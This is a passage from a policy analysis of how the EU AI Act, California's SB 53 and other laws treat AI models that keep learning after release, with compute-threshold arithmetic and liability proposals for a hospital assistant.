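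The notes have very little effect on the legal obligations for the model itself. They don't change any weights, so the vendor doesn't become the provider of a new general-purpose model. If the underlying model has systemic risk, its developer should account for customers adding memories when it assesses that risk. That assessment concerns large-scale dangers and would not normally cover missed cases on a hospital ward.

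### The same assistant with changing weights

If the vendor uses the weekly corrections to train an adapter, the high-risk rules stay the same, because they depend on whether the vendor planned the change, not on which part of the system changed. Planning becomes harder, though, because a weight update can affect every answer. The vendor would need to test far more after each update to show that the assistant was still within its limits.

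The vendor might want to try new weights on one ward before using them everywhere. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. For high-risk systems, Article 60 permits this testing with a test plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. The July 2026 amendments extended this route to products such as medical devices. It suits an occasional trial much better than one repeated every week. No similar route seems to exist for general-purpose models, so Schnurr considers it unclear whether a company that tries an updated model on some of its users is doing research or deploying it.

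The rules on general-purpose models become relevant to the vendor because it is changing another company's model. According to the law firm Freshfields, a vendor that can't find out or estimate the original training compute instead uses a fixed limit of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model.

The result can depend on whether weekly updates count separately or together. The Continual-ARC training run gives a rough idea of scale. It took 263 hours on an H100 chip, which performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual for training, so it used no more than about 10²¹ FLOP. If each weekly update used that much, then:

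$$\frac{10^{25}/3}{10^{21}} \approx 3{,}300 \text{ weeks} \qquad\qquad \frac{10^{23}/3}{10^{21}} \approx 33 \text{ weeks}$$

It isn't clear whether the guidelines treat a year of weekly training as one modification or as 52. With a smaller model, the vendor would pass the limit in week 34 if the updates counted together, but never if they counted separately. With a systemic-risk model, it would take more than 60 years to reach the limit even if the updates counted together.

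Whether a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider would matter less than one might expect. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, its duties as a provider would cover only the modification, such as documenting the new training data. The high-risk rules protect patients much more.

The July amendments could weaken some of that protection. They allow the Commission to limit certain duties for Annex I products, including those in Article 15, if other EU legislation protects people equally well. The Commission has to specify these cases by August 2027. It cannot use this power to limit the articles on new assessments and on monitoring after sale.

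### California, New York and Illinois

The US state laws on frontier AI apply to developers of the most advanced models, so they would not normally cover a hospital vendor. California's SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This total includes compute from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer, which makes the law clearer than the EU rules on later training. A model could therefore become a frontier model through training on live use.

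Under SB 53, a developer has to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. Each large developer has to explain in its published framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, and the law gives no numerical test. A developer that retrained its model every day could decide that no single day's change was substantial, and outsiders would have to judge that decision against the developer's own criteria. A user's growing memory store would probably not trigger the reporting duty, which arises when the developer deploys a version of the model.

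New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's approach closely. The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and leaves much the same uncertainty about gradual change.

SB 53 doesn't require outside audits. Illinois' SB 315 raises the question of how useful such audits would be for learning systems, which depends on what the auditor examines. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own framework can't fault it for skipping a test that the framework didn't include. To detect drift, the auditor would also need to test current systems with their stores, or at least check that the company had done so.

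### Rules elsewhere

Few other laws seem to mention learning after release, but the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, does. According to Schnurr, its list of safety components includes those with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Such a component might stop a machine when a person comes too close, so a regulator has an obvious reason to ask whether learning could make it react later.

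The UK has no general AI statute, but its medicines regulator has a project called Ship of Theseus on medical software that adapts in use. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal output to correct the problem, for instance by training the model further. The rules don't set up a separate assessment for systems that learn from their users.

### Small models below the compute thresholds

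The Mint columnist argues that learning after release will make compute thresholds obsolete. Regulators use training compute as a rough measure of what a model can do. A small model that keeps learning could become much more capable than its size suggests while staying below every threshold. For example, a model that trained continuously in a hospital might become very good at identifying treatments that could kill someone without being detected.

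The arithmetic supports part of this argument. It would take about 100,000 training runs like the one in Continual-ARC to use 10²⁶ operations, yet a single run made Qwen noticeably better at unfamiliar puzzles. Similarly, the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge reports that institutions have quickly changed the capabilities of openly available models with fairly small sets of training data. It also notes that few current modifications should meet the EU's one-third test.

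There is less evidence that small models can catch up with much larger ones this way. Qwen still solved only about half as many held-out tasks after its training as the stronger model that taught it. The gap could close further in narrow subjects, and a narrow skill may be enough to cause harm. Compute thresholds therefore still seem useful for deciding which developers should run expensive tests for large-scale risks, but they are a poor way to detect that a particular small model has become dangerous.

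One reply is that duties can depend on use instead of compute. The EU's high-risk rules have no compute threshold, so they would cover the hospital assistant even if its model were tiny. The Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold as posing systemic risk, but only if the model comes to its attention. The criteria include how readily the model learns new tasks and how many people use it. Use-based rules also have a gap, because they cover only listed purposes, and someone who trains a small model to commit fraud will not apply for a conformity assessment.

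The columnist would base responsibility on effects. Developers would have to build safeguards that survive continual learning. Beyond that point, the people who deploy a model would be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for any resulting harm however careful they had been. He compares this to electricity, where the supplier is responsible up to the meter and the household is responsible for its own wiring.

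The comparison fits a hospital that trains a private copy better than a shared model. With central retraining, one customer's corrections can change the answers everyone else gets, whereas one household's wiring doesn't alter its neighbours' electricity. Strict liability may also fall on someone who can't reduce the risk. A hospital can decide which corrections to submit, but it usually can't inspect the weights or change the update rule. Liability provides compensation after the harm, which is little help if the harm is very large or the person responsible can't pay.

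Proving what caused the harm would also be difficult. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez points out that a harmful answer might come from the original training, from learning in use, or from both. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the court would still have to decide whether the developer's safeguards were good enough to end its responsibility at the "meter". Dated copies of the weights and the store would make that much easier to establish.

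Barez also suggests that evaluators report how long a result should remain valid and what would trigger a new test. The EU's exception for planned changes comes closest to this, because a provider that relies on it must describe the permitted changes before the system starts to learn.
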